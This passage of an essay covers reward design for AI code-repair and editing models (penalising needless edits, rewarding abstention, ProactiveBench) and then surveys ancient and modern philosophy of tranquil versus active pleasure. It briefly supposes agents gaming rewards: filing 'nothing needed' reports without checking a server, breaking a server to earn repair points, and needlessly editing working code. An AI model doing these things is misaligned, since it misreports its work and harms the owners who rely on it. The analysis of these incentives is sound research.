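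A working repair with an excess of 0.3 gets the same reward as a failed one, and a larger rewrite gets less. The model gains nothing by leaving a faulty program unchanged, because the program then fails the tests and the reward is −0.2. The next table compares this reward with two simpler ones on kinds of faults that were absent from training.

| Reward | Working repairs | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
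| Passing the tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The model made much smaller edits with the combined reward and repaired slightly more programs. (Rewarding only small edits worked almost as well because the smallest repair in these tasks was also a correct one.) Its general programming ability did not decline. On real faults in Java programs, it changed an average of 35.3 tokens (the words and symbols that make up code), down from 51.9 before training, but it repaired only about 7% of these programs both before and after. Reinforcement learning also generalised better than imitation. A copy trained to imitate the smallest repairs fixed 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of faults but only 45.8% of those with new kinds.

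Every program in the training set was faulty, so Zhu and colleagues did not train the model to leave correct code alone. Their formula would still reward this. Leaving a correct program unchanged would earn 0.1, while a harmless edit to 5% of it would earn 0.05. *CROCODIL* (2026) describes a reward with a similar effect, which multiplies a score for similarity to the old code by a score for successful execution. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an unchanged program earns 1 if it was already correct and 0 if it was not.

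*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. When the code needs no edit, the model earns a reward of 1 for suggesting nothing and 0 for any suggestion. Such cases made up 45% of the examples in the first stage of training, in which the model imitates correct answers, and 20.9% in the first round of reinforcement learning.

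If the reference answer contains an edit and the model suggests nothing, another language model judges whether holding back was acceptable. Holding back earns the reward if it scores at least 0.5, while a suggested edit needs 0.8. The developers found that models did better with real users when the grading was lenient towards holding back in unclear cases.

It is hard to say how much the reward for silence contributed. In a randomised test, Copilot users given the final system dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions per user than those given its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The final system also changed how the editor displayed suggestions. One such change, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, reduced dismissals by 22.40% with the model held fixed. Measuring the effect of the reward would require comparing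 the model with one trained without it.

A reward for holding back can easily be set too high. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports on ProactiveBench, in which De Min and colleagues showed models images with missing information, such as an object hidden behind blocks. The models could ask a person to move the blocks, but most of the 22 tested rarely asked for such help. The researchers then trained two small models with a reward for asking that was lower than the reward for a correct answer. These reached accuracies of 37.4% and 38.6%, better than any of the 22. When asking earned as much as a correct answer, the model asked constantly and accuracy fell to 5.4%.

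Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and a request for help gets a. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. Leaving aside what happens after the request, asking gives a higher expected reward than answering whenever a is greater than p. If a is 0.5, this happens only when the guess is more likely wrong than right. If a is 1, asking is never worse than answering, however easy the question.

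A server agent would have the same problem if it earned full points for every report that nothing needed doing. It would write the report each morning without looking at the server. Copilot's reward avoids this by rewarding silence only where silence was acceptable, but that requires knowing which cases those are. For bugs, the method of Gloaguen and colleagues identifies them with little effort. Any bug with a known repair can be turned into a task that needs no change, and a failed repair provides a half-fixed program on which abstaining should earn nothing. Training on both kinds of task along with ordinary bugs would reward an agent for checking before it decides.

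### Whether training creates the tendency to act

Gloaguen and colleagues think the needless edits probably come from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. This is plausible, because an attempt that makes no edit fails any task that requires one, so training makes such attempts less likely. But they infer this from the models' behaviour and did not run a training experiment.

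The tendency could have other causes. A model trained only to predict text may produce a patch after a bug report because its training data probably contains many such pairs. A bug report also implies that the bug exists, and models often go along with what a user believes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this compliance to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. If they are right, training is still responsible, but removing the bias would require changing the ratings as well as the coding tasks.

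Zhu and colleagues found that a model makes larger edits when it is trained only to pass tests than when it is also penalized for excess editing. This does not prove that the reward for passing tests caused the large edits, since the model may have edited just as much before training. Checking this would require comparing the model trained only to pass tests with the original model on the same faults.

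Liu and colleagues found that newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at abstaining, as one would expect if rewarding models for finishing tasks makes them less restrained. In the Claude and Gemini families, however, abstention improved by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Developers change many things between versions, so neither trend isolates the effect of the reward, but the Claude and Gemini results show that models can become more capable without becoming worse at abstaining.

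The usual rewards probably fail to correct needless action, because they give the same score to an agent that makes harmless but needless changes and one that leaves things alone. Whether they also cause it is an open question. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model only on real bugs and another on a mixture of real, half-fixed and already fixed bugs, with no reward for needless edits, then comparing both with the original. If the first copy edited working programs more often than the original did, the training would have created at least part of the bias toward needless action. If it edited them equally often and only the second copy improved, the original model would already have had the bias.

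## The ancient dispute over pleasure at rest and pleasure in motion

Greek philosophers disagreed about whether people who have what they need and want nothing more are living well. Some held that such people have reached the best possible condition. Others thought that pleasure comes from satisfying wants, so a person without wants has no more pleasure than a stone.

### Full jars and leaking jars

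The comparison with a stone goes back to Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC. Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, tells Socrates that people should let their desires grow as large as possible and be strong and clever enough to satisfy them all. Socrates infers that it must then be wrong to say that people who want nothing are happy. Callicles agrees, because otherwise stones and corpses would be extremely happy.

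Socrates asks Callicles to imagine two men who each own several jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, and once he has filled them he gives them no further thought. The other man's jars leak, and he has to keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Callicles still prefers the second life. He says that the man with full jars no longer feels any joy or pain, and that a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in.

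A jar that loses ten litres a day and receives ten has a large inflow, but its level never rises. Callicles values the filling itself, so he is not defending progress in the sense of ending up better off. Thomas Hobbes later described happiness in a similar way, as a continual movement from one desire to the next. Socrates points out that a large inflow needs an equally large outflow, and calls this the life of a plover, a bird that ancient commentators describe as excreting while it eats. He then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching all his life, and Callicles says that he could.

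The story of the jars is not quite fair to Callicles. Socrates makes the supplies scarce, the work hard and the penalty for stopping severe. It would be harder to pity someone who filled leaking jars easily and enjoyed it. But a life of satisfying wants requires constantly having new ones, and Callicles admits that wants are painful.

Socrates builds another argument on this admission. A thirsty person who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking together, and both stop when the thirst is gone. But he argues that nobody can be doing well and badly at the same time, just as an eye can't be both healthy and diseased, so pleasure can't be the same as doing well. A defender of pleasure could answer that how well people are doing depends on the balance of pleasure over pain, even when they feel both. Callicles instead says that everybody knows some pleasures are better than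 others, which gives up his claim that the pleasant and the good are the same.

Socrates says that the man with full jars is at ease and that the orderly life is happier, but neither he nor Callicles claims that the man is enjoying himself. If pleasure consists in filling, Callicles is right that a full man has none. Anyone who still thinks the full man is happy has to deny either that happiness is pleasure, as Socrates does, or that pleasure is filling, as Epicurus did two or three generations later.

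### Epicurus on the limit of pleasure

Like Callicles, Epicurus (341–270 BC) makes pleasure the goal of life, but in his *Letter to Menoeceus* he defines it as "the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul". He says that a pleasant life comes from clear thinking, not from drinking parties and expensive fish, because clear thinking removes the beliefs that frighten people, such as the belief that death is an evil. He also says that bread and water give the highest pleasure to someone who is hungry.

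Epicurus distinguished pleasures of rest from pleasures of motion in a book that is now lost. Diogenes Laertius records the distinction in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated in 1925), a collection of philosophers' lives probably from the third century AD. Epicurus counted peace of mind and freedom from pain as pleasures of rest, and said that joy and delight consist in "motion and activity". Scholars call the first kind static, or katastematic, and the second kinetic. On the common reading, drinking when thirsty is a kinetic pleasure and no longer being thirsty is a static one.

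Epicurus also held that static pleasure has an upper limit. In *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of forty short sayings, he says that pleasure is greatest when all pain is gone. After that, bodily pleasure can vary but not increase. He adds that, for someone who understands this limit, unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time.

A fuller defence comes from Cicero, in *About the Ends of Goods and Evils, Book I* (translated in 1914), a dialogue of 45 BC that scholars usually call *De Finibus*. Cicero rejected Epicureanism but had attended its teachers' lectures, and he gives the case for it to a friend named Torquatus. Together with Epicurus's own statements, it comes to this:

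1. Every animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain from birth, while its nature is still uncorrupted. Pleasure is therefore the good and pain the evil.
2. Anyone who is aware of their own condition is either in pleasure or in pain, with no state in between.
3. A person who is aware and has no pain of body or mind is therefore in pleasure.
4. Pleasure grows only as pain is removed. When no pain is left, it can change in kind but not in amount.

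Freedom from pain and disturbance is therefore the greatest pleasure, and so the greatest good.

The appeal to newborn animals may not support this conclusion. Newborns seek milk and warmth, and ancient critics objected that these are pleasures in motion. Torquatus argues that there is no middle state between pleasure and pain, because release from hunger or thirst is gratifying and whatever gratifies us is a pleasure. That is convincing for the moment of release. But someone who ate two hours ago no longer feels relieved, and Epicurus has to show that this person is in pleasure too.

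Epicurus has a different argument for the claim that pleasure stops growing once pain is gone. He writes that people feel the need for pleasure only when its absence pains them. But something can be good for a person who feels no need for it. Suppose bread takes a hungry person from −5 to 0 on a scale of pleasure and pain, and a feast takes the same person from −5 to +3. Epicurus has to say that the scale stops at 0 and that the feast differs from the bread only in flavour. Yet a person who has eaten the bread may well not miss the feast even if it would have added pleasure.

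### A sleeper or a corpse

The Cyrenaics, followers of Socrates's companion Aristippus of Cyrene, also made pleasure the goal of life but thought Epicurus was wrong about what pleasure is. Diogenes Laertius reports that they regarded pleasure as a smooth motion and pain as a rough one. Freedom from pain is not a motion, so they placed it between the two and compared it to being asleep. They also denied that people get pleasure from remembering or expecting good things, because the movement in the mind wears off with time. A Cyrenaic therefore has to keep finding new pleasures, as Callicles's man has to keep filling his jars.

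Voorhoeve (2021), in *The Pleasures of Tranquillity*, cites a harsher version of the objection from Clement of Alexandria, an early Christian writer. Clement says the Cyrenaics called the absence of pain the condition of a dead man.

Epicurus has a good answer to this version of the objection. He holds that good and evil both require awareness, and that death is the loss of awareness. A corpse, a stone and a person in dreamless sleep are free from pain but not in pleasure, because they are not aware of their condition. The objection is stronger in the case of someone who is awake and comfortable but has nothing particular to enjoy. Epicurus can count boredom as a disturbance, but if the person isn't bored, Epicurus still has to explain why the state is pleasant.

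Voorhoeve tries to explain it by describing what a tranquil person enjoys. Such people can be glad that they are healthy and no longer anxious, as a woman may be glad of an easy pregnancy because she knows how difficult pregnancies can be. They can also take pride in having freed themselves from false fears, feel secure in having what they need, and enjoy feeling in control of their lives.

The items on Voorhoeve's list do sound like pleasures, but several involve thinking about something, such as past troubles or one's own achievement. A Cyrenaic could call these joys, which Epicurus himself counted as pleasures in motion. If so, the list shows that a tranquil life can be very pleasant, but not that tranquillity makes it so.

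Pursuing tranquillity also means giving some things up. Epicurus recommended keeping the desires that health and peace of mind require, such as those for food and friendship, and getting rid of desires based on false beliefs, such as the desire for fame. Other natural desires are harmless as long as people don't mind leaving them unsatisfied. Voorhoeve infers that an Epicurean should avoid deep commitment to any risky project other than becoming tranquil, and should choose friends whose welfare is fairly secure.

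He gives himself as an example. He strongly wants to see all his children reach their mid-twenties, but he would have to live to 70, and he has about a 17% chance of dying before then. If he could neither reduce that chance nor stop worrying about it, Epicurus would advise him to want something safer, such as for somebody close to the children to look after them. Epicureans thus keep their desires satisfied partly by having more modest ones. This would not have persuaded Callicles, but it does answer his complaint that most people praise moderation only because they can't get what they want. Epicureans recommend moderation even to people who could get more, because wanting more would expose them to worry.

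### Two things under one name

Cicero gives his own objections in the second book of the dialogue. He asks Torquatus whether a thirsty man feels pleasure in drinking, and whether it is the same pleasure he feels once his thirst is gone. Torquatus answers that they are different kinds, since the pleasure of quenching thirst is in motion and the pleasure of having quenched it is stable. Cicero then asks why he calls such unlike things by the same name.

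Cicero objects to more than the Epicureans' use of the name "pleasure". He argues that being without pain and having pleasure are two different things, which the Epicureans try to treat as one. In ordinary life, many people seem to be neither rejoicing nor suffering. Cicero then imagines a man who is not thirsty mixing wine for one who is, and asks whether both are enjoying the same pleasure.

An Epicurean can reply that the man who mixes the wine is better off, because he is already free from thirst while the drinker is still getting rid of it. This reply is consistent, but it means the drinker's obvious enjoyment gives him no advantage. Torquatus has just said that everyone free from pain is in the greatest pleasure, so he can't say that the man who mixes the wine is merely comfortable.

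Cicero also finds a contradiction in Epicurus, who says both that pleasure is the goal of life and that people who are free from pain have no need of pleasure. An Epicurean could reply that they need no further pleasure because they already have the greatest one. But this works only if the absence of pain is a pleasure, which Cicero denies.

Torquatus is at his best on a story that Cicero has him tell about a statue of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus with its hand stretched out. The hand as it is wants nothing, runs the Stoic argument. If pleasure were a good, the hand would want pleasure, so pleasure is not a good. Torquatus thinks that this refutes the Cyrenaics but not Epicurus. If the greatest pleasure is freedom from pain, a hand without pain lacks nothing because it already has that pleasure. (Callicles might have pointed out that the hand belonged to a statue.)

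### What static pleasure is

Whether these replies succeed depends on what Epicurus meant by static pleasure. Most of his writings are lost, and specialists disagree. Knutsson (2019) compares several of their accounts.

Julia Annas thinks static and kinetic pleasure are two different kinds of pleasure. Kinetic pleasure is what people feel while a lack is being filled, and static pleasure is the resulting freedom from pain and trouble. On her reading, Epicurus saw pleasure as what comes from fulfilling a desire, not as one uniform sensation, which would explain why drinking and no longer being thirsty both count as pleasure. But her account is hard to reconcile with the Epicurean doctrine that pleasure can still vary once all pain has gone. If kinetic pleasures occur only while something is lacking, they can't provide variety for a person who lacks nothing.

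Justin Gosling and Christopher Taylor hold that any painless conscious life is pleasure, provided that "life" means living as one's species characteristically does and not simply being alive. On this view, a person in static pleasure would be walking, eating, talking and thinking without pain or worry. This is the most direct answer to the comparison of static pleasure with sleep, because the person is doing ordinary human things.

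John Cooper thinks there is only one feeling of pleasure, which can come either from a movement of body or mind, such as tasting good food or getting excited about a new idea, or simply from healthy and undisturbed functioning. He supports this by claiming that waking awareness always feels either pleasant or unpleasant. If he is right, Cicero is wrong that the word "pleasure" covers two different things, but it becomes harder to explain why the feeling should be greatest when nothing is moving.

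Jeffrey Purinton holds almost the opposite view, that the absence of pain and trouble does not feel good but is still the best condition a mind can be in. His view does not have to identify a pleasant feeling in a person who is merely free from pain, but it concedes much of Cicero's case, since most people use "pleasure" for something that feels pleasant.

Phillip Mitsis explains static pleasure through the Epicurean's beliefs. Someone who understands that death is nothing to fear and that the gods don't interfere may feel a particular pleasure in holding these beliefs. Static pleasure would then be a definite feeling, though it is less clear that a painless body could provide it.

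Critics mainly ask why any of this should rank above joy. Epicurus's answer, as Annas reports it, is that people who find freedom from trouble too negative a goal have false beliefs about what they need. Once they correct these beliefs, he thought, they will see that they wanted peace all along and that more exciting goals brought them pain. Knutsson finds this unconvincing, because plenty of people have probably thought carefully about it and still disagree.

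Cooper answers that static pleasure is purer, since an intense kinetic pleasure usually comes with an intense desire, which is stressful. But he allows that many kinetic pleasures, such as listening to music, gardening or talking with friends, involve no stress. So purity can't explain why static pleasure would be better than these.

Knutsson proposes to count such pleasures as static. People who are absorbed in music or gardening are usually free from worry, boredom and dissatisfaction, so the experience may be good because it is tranquil. Every remaining kinetic pleasure would then be mixed with something bad. He denies that this is only relabelling, because it is a claim about which experiences contain discomfort. But the proposal leaves open whether listening to music is good only because nothing is troubling the listener, or also because of the music. It also means that a static pleasure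 can involve a lot of activity.

### Activity without progress

Aristotle, who died when Epicurus was about nineteen, had already described activity of this kind. In *Metaphysics* Θ.6, he asks which things a person can be doing and have done at the same time. Someone building a house has not yet built it, and someone learning a thing has not yet learned it. But Aristotle says that a person who sees something has already seen it, and that the same is true of understanding and of living well.

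Building a house aims at a result that comes at the end, so a builder who has to stop on the fiftieth of a hundred days has no house. Once the house is finished, the building is over. Seeing has its purpose in itself and is complete at every moment, so someone who has to stop looking at the sea after fifty seconds has still seen it. Seeing can also continue without getting any closer to completion.

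This test has difficulties with some verbs. A person who is walking has already walked some distance, which would seem to put walking in the same class as seeing. Aristotle's answer in *Nicomachean Ethics* 10.4 is that a walk is defined by where it starts and where it is going, so no part of it is the whole walk. (In 2008 Myles Burnyeat argued that the passage in the *Metaphysics*, though by Aristotle, did not originally belong there. The claims about pleasure in the *Ethics* do not depend on where it belongs.)

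Aristotle thinks that pleasure, like seeing, is complete at any moment, and that prolonging it does not make it more complete. He also notes that every motion has a speed, but while one can become pleased quickly or slowly, one can't be pleased quickly. This counts against the Cyrenaic view that pleasure is a motion. When a hungry person eats, he argues, the pleasure comes from the activity of the part that is still healthy, not from filling the lack, and contemplation is pleasant without involving any lack.

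Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* 7.14 that there is an "activity of immobility" as well as of movement, and that pleasure lies more in rest than in movement. In his view, a god always enjoys a single, simple pleasure, while humans like change because a defect in their nature prevents any one thing from pleasing them forever.

People who compare a static life with an active one may be asking both whether anyone is doing anything and whether anything is getting better. A life can have only activity, only improvement, both, or neither.

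| | Something is getting better | Nothing is getting better |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is active | Drinking when thirsty, building a house, learning | Seeing, contemplating |
| Nobody is active | A wound healing during sleep | Dreamless sleep, a stone |

A man whose jars are full could still look at the sea or talk with Socrates, though Callicles assumes he must be like a stone. The Cyrenaics make the same assumption when they compare freedom from pain to the condition of a sleeper. Epicurus is harder to place, because his surviving sentence groups motion with activity and contrasts both with rest. Gosling and Taylor read his static pleasure as close to Aristotle's complete activity, while Purinton reads it as a condition that someone can be in without doing anything in particular.

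Aristotle and Epicurus would still disagree about what makes the restful life good. For Aristotle, the value lies in the activity, and the absence of pain only leaves a person free to engage in it. Cicero makes a similar point against the Cyrenaics, citing Aristotle's view that humans are born to understand and act, as a horse is born to gallop and an ox to plough.

Some great pleasures don't fit Aristotle's account easily. A listener who has heard four notes has not yet heard the tune, and much of the enjoyment of a tune comes from how it develops. The hearing may be complete at every moment, but the listener seems to enjoy the tune and not just the hearing. Completeness also doesn't guarantee value, because staring at a blank wall is as complete as looking at the sea. Aristotle therefore says that the best activity also requires a healthy sense or mind and a fine object.

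### Tranquilism

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) defends the Epicurean idea of an upper limit, drawing also on Buddhism. He defines the limit as the absence of craving instead of the absence of pain. A craving is a consciously felt need to change something about one's present experience. In his view, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if it contains no craving, and the stronger the craving, the worse the moment.

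Gloor thinks this explains some unusual cases of pain. People with pain asymbolia report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. If their pain is not bad for them, ordinary pain may be bad because of the wish for it to stop. A craving can also stop being a problem without being satisfied. For example, someone at work who longs to be at the beach may start an enjoyable conversation with a colleague and forget about the beach.

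Gloor's main example is a person lying half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning, with no discomfort and nothing to do. The person learns that two hours of the most intense pleasure of their life are available nearby, but they would have to walk through the cold for a minute and would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor says that staying in bed is perfectly fine. If the person starts to crave the pleasure, the bed becomes less comfortable and they have a reason to go, but without a craving, nothing about the present moment needs to change.

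The example makes it plausible that someone who stays in bed is not making a mistake, but it doesn't show that both choices are equally good for them. The walk is unpleasant and the person will forget everything, which may explain some of our willingness to stay. A fairer test would leave out the walk and the forgetting, and ask whether the pleasure would add anything to the night.

Gloor and Epicurus would answer Callicles differently. Epicurus denied that a stone or a corpse feels pleasure, because neither is aware of anything. Gloor's definition covers only experiences, but he argues that a natural extension would rank unconsciousness among the best states, since nobody experiences a problem in it. Dreamless sleep would then be as good as the happiest hour of a person's life. He accepts that, by this measure alone, an empty world would be better than one with many happy beings and a few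 who suffer. He adds that other moral reasons, such as respect for people's goals, can override that judgement.

Many people will object that tranquilism gives joy no weight of its own. Suppose two days are both free of craving, but one is calm throughout and the other includes an hour of delight at seeing an old friend. On Gloor's account, neither day is better as an experience, because pleasure is useful only for driving out cravings. Some people put off eating to enjoy a good dinner more. Callicles would approve, but a tranquilist has to count their hours of hunger as a loss that the dinner can't make up for.

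Gloor considers the hardest cases for his view, such as holding one's newborn child or meeting a lost love after years apart. He replies that much of their importance comes from what they mean in a person's life, and that the same feelings would lose much of their appeal if they came from false memories and trickery. He suggests that the remaining difference between intense pleasure and contentment is like that between eating pizza and eating potatoes. In his view, someone absorbed in the potatoes who wants nothing else has a flawless experience too. Accomplishing a goal may also be valuable in itself, but his theory is only about experiences.

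This reply accounts for part of the value of such moments, but the objection concerns the delight that remains when their meaning is set aside. Gloor answers that a contented person does not miss this delight. He must therefore assume, as Epicurus did, that an experience can't be improved for someone who feels no need to improve it. A hedonist can accept everything Gloor says about craving and still reject this assumption. Gloor acknowledges that the choice is partly a matter of interpretation, which neuroscience can't settle, and that people who rarely have strong cravings and are often motivated by happy anticipation may find his view less attractive.

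## Whether value lies in how things are, in improvement or in preservation

Gloor judges experience one moment at a time, so for him a tranquil hour is just as good after a year of misery as after a year of calm. Many modern philosophers think this view is incomplete.

Suppose three towns each have a library that rates 8 out of 10. The first town's library rated 3 a decade ago and has steadily improved. The second town's has always rated 8. The third town has just torn down a century-old library that also rated 8 and built the present one in its place. Someone who cares only about how things are has no reason to prefer one town over another. Someone who also values improvement can prefer the first town, while someone who values preservation will think the third has lost something, even though its library's rating is unchanged.

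### Desire without an end

In "Of the Difference of Manners", chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that happiness in this life, which he calls felicity, is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next. He denies that it consists in "the repose of a mind satisfied", and says that the greatest good described by the old moral philosophers does not exist. In his view, a person whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses have stopped.

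Hobbes argues that people want to make sure they can go on satisfying their desires, not just to enjoy a thing once. They therefore seek one power after another until they die. They do so because they cannot secure what they already have without acquiring more, and not always because they hope for greater delight or can't be content with moderate power. Even the most powerful kings pass laws at home and fight wars abroad to protect their position.

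This is an argument about preservation. Hobbes's king expands to protect what he already has, like the agent that has its 100 paperclips and builds a fortress around them. If somebody else guaranteed his safety, he would no longer have this reason to expand.

Hobbes also observes that once a king feels secure, he starts to desire something else, such as fame, ease or admiration. But people may keep wanting new things without being any happier for it. Nor does a desire have to be for something new. A woman talking with an old friend may just want the conversation to continue. She is getting what she wants without progressing to anything else.

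### Two lives with the same total

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman accepts that it matters how well off people are at each moment, but denies that the value of a life is the sum of its moments. He imagines one life that begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends with success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Even if both contain the same total of momentary well-being, he expects most people to judge the rising life better. His claim is more careful than the view that only improvement matters, which implies that a life that rose from agony to mild discomfort would be better than one that was delightful throughout.

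Velleman also thinks that valuing a life by adding up its moments has an odd consequence. Every happy year would raise the lowest total the life could fall to, so fifteen good years of childhood would still count in its favor whatever came later. He says that readers of a biography do not think this way after the opening chapters. A defender of totals can reply that those years were worth having and that nothing can take them away. The readers may only be leaving open how the rest of the life will go.

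Velleman's better argument is about how events in a life relate to each other. In an example from Michael Slote, one politician wins high office after years of failure, while another holds it when young and never regains it. Velleman suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would not much mind whether ten years of success came in his thirties or his fifties, but would care whether they rewarded years of effort or came before a collapse. If he won the lottery and retired instead of winning the election, his well-being might rise just as much, but his earlier struggles would have been pointless.

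Velleman makes the same point about marriage. In one life, a marriage ends in divorce after ten troubled years, and a happy second marriage follows immediately. In another, the couple stay together through ten troubled years and then become happy. A person might be equally well off at every moment in both lives, yet see the bad years as wasted in the first and as the foundation of later happiness in the second.

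These examples strengthen the case against adding up moments, but they weaken the case for valuing improvement. The lottery winner's life also improves, and well-being follows the same curve in both marriages, so the amount of improvement cannot explain the difference in value. Velleman concludes that no formula applied to amounts of momentary well-being can give the value of a life, even if it takes their order into account. If he is right, a progress reward calculated from those amounts cannot do so either.

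*It's Not the Slope that Matters*, by Hersch and Weltman, argues that a rise in well-being over a lifetime adds no value in itself. It compares two versions of Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button ages normally and has 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button goes through the same stages in reverse. Each life totals 52 units.

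Hersch and Weltman explain the preference for a rising life by what people want when they look ahead. After two stages, Forwards Button has 45 units to come and Backwards Button only 17. Anyone would rather have the 45, but this is a preference for a better future, regardless of the life's shape. If Backwards Button got 15 and then 20 after the third stage, his life would be V-shaped, and he would still prefer it to continued decline because it contains more good. People also prefer to have bad things behind them, and in a rising life more of them are.

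This explains what people want for themselves partway through life, but it explains less well why the rising life still seems better when a stranger compares two completed lives. Hersch and Weltman reply that such comparisons need not favour the rising life, since rising lives do not always make better stories.

A further difficulty is that if a rise were worth having, it would also be worth some sacrifice. Suppose a child's life would otherwise be level at 10 units of well-being a stage. Lowering infancy to 8 would give the life a rise, so parents would have at least some reason to do it. Those who value an upward slope can say that the loss of 2 units always outweighs the gain in shape, but if every loss does so, shape can only matter between lives with equal totals. None of this refutes Velleman's examples of the election and the marriage, which do not depend on slope.

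Dorsey (2015) tries to show that such relations can matter even if the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. He argues that an event can be better for someone at the time because of how it relates to other events. In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown discusses Dorsey's example of the Heisman Trophy, an award for American college football. Winning it after years of training is better for the winner than stumbling into the ceremony and receiving it by luck. If so, relations between events could affect the total value of a life by changing the value of single moments.

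Brown objects that later events would then change how well off a person was earlier. Suppose the winner becomes insufferable and loses all his friends a year later. It seems implausible that this made him less well off when he received the trophy. Brown also asks whether the original comparison included the value of these relations. If it did not, adding that value makes the two totals unequal, and the puzzle disappears. If it did, adding up moments still makes the two lives equally good, which contradicts the judgement Dorsey set out to explain.

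A reward function can deal with part of this problem. If the state includes a record of the athlete's training, winning after years of practice can receive a higher reward than winning by luck. But the state at the moment of victory cannot include what happens a year later. The designer would have to adjust the reward afterwards, and would then be scoring the whole period.

### When success uses up a project

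People who live for improvement face a different difficulty when they succeed. *The Midlife Crisis* (Setiya, 2014) begins with the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had devoted his youth to social reform. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at that instant, and realised that he would not.

Mill came to think that his pleasures had depended on "struggle and privation". He found relief in Wordsworth's poetry, whose pleasures did not require anything to be wrong with the world. Setiya connects this with Aristotle's preference for contemplation over politics and war. Nobody should start a war to have a chance to show courage, and it would be insane to create injustice to have something to reform. An agent that breaks a server to earn points for repairing it does something similar.

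Setiya's own diagnosis uses a distinction close to Aristotle's between building a house and seeing. In his book *Midlife*, he calls an activity telic if it aims at a final state that completes and so exhausts it, as writing a paper does. Atelic activities have no such end point, so a person can stop doing them but cannot finish them. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes his examples, which include reading, walking, parenting and spending time with friends.

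Someone whose life consists of projects is therefore always trying to finish what gives their life meaning. Each success ends one source of meaning, so they need another. Setiya does not recommend giving up projects. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* reports that he suggests solving a problem for the sake of working on it, instead of working only to solve it.

This is a good answer to Hobbes, because it describes an active life that doesn't depend on moving from one object to the next. Achievements can still have lasting value. Completing a bridge ends the engineer's pursuit of building it, but the bridge continues to carry people across the river.

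An activity without an end point can also depend on things going wrong. A doctor who valued treating patients above everything else would have little to enjoy in a healthy town. Setiya's advice works best for activities that can continue in good conditions, such as reading and friendship, or when the doctor also cares about the patients' health.

### Keeping what already exists

Velleman and Setiya discuss how lives go, while the philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed things people value, such as works of art, buildings and institutions. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, published in 2011 after his death, he argued that people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better.

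Cohen distinguished between valuing a thing and valuing the amount of value it contains. Someone who cares only about the amount would not object to destroying a fine building and replacing it with an equally fine one. Cohen thought this attitude misses something, because valuing a particular thing partly means wanting that thing to continue. Friendship is perhaps the clearest case, since a person who would exchange a friend for a slightly more amusing one does not value the friend the way friends usually value each other.

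Cohen did not claim that this reason always outweighs all others. Suppose the century-old library merits 80 points on a finer scale and its replacement would merit 83. A town that only maximizes value makes the exchange. If it keeps making such exchanges, each gaining 3 points, then after six in total it will have a library worth 98 and nothing left of the original. A simple way to represent Cohen's view is to give the existing library a bonus of, say, 10 points. The town then rejects the building worth 83 but would accept one worth 95.

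With this bonus, the town would keep whichever of the two libraries, worth 80 and 83, was there first. Each replacement would have to be more than 10 points better than the last, so the town could never return to a library it had replaced, even though the rule may look irrational. It is harder to decide how large the bonus should be, and Cohen's argument gives no number.

Demolishing a library has other disadvantages, such as noise, expense and the distress of people who loved it. To set these aside, suppose the exchange happens overnight, costs nothing, and nobody finds out. Some people will still think something valuable has been lost. Others will say there is nothing to regret if readers have a better library and nobody is upset. Cohen's argument is unlikely to persuade them, because they deny that the particular building matters apart from what it does for people.

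Most people would take that view of a web server. Its owner wants web pages to load, so moving the pages to better machines loses nothing the owner values. Cohen's argument applies to things people value for their own sake, so it is narrower than an impact penalty measured from the starting state, which can discourage changes to worthless things as well as valuable ones. A designer could express Cohen's preference by recording in the state which library is the original and adding points for as long as it stands.

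The main political objection is that a preference for existing things protects bad arrangements. Cohen, a socialist, replied that his argument covers only what is valuable. Injustice has no value of this kind, so nobody has a reason to conserve it. He also thought capitalism threatened conservation, because markets encourage people to replace valuable things whenever they can profit from it.

The reply is convincing when the bad thing has nothing good about it, but many arrangements are mixed. A landed estate may have beautiful gardens that only badly paid labour can maintain. On Cohen's view, the gardens provide some reason against a reform that would destroy them. The injustice can outweigh that reason, but the labourers may fairly ask why the gardens should count against them at all, when they had no say in creating them and rarely get to enjoy them.

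It is also unclear what preservation requires when the valuable thing is alive or in use. A language survives only if people keep speaking it, and they change it as they speak. Freezing its vocabulary to protect it would therefore interfere with it.

### Happiness as prediction error

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness at each step as its temporal difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the agent's own estimate of future reward and may be wrong. Daswani and Leike set aside whether any agent consciously experiences happiness.

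Reward can be identified with pleasure rather than happiness. One formal reason to distinguish reward from happiness is that adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the problem the agent has to solve, but would make the agent much happier if reward and happiness were the same.

An agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because correct estimates leave no error on average. That includes the server agent once it has learned to expect the server to stay healthy forever. If the owner doubled the reward, the agent would be happy until its estimate rose from 10 to 20. Its happiness would also be zero if the server were down forever and the agent knew it.

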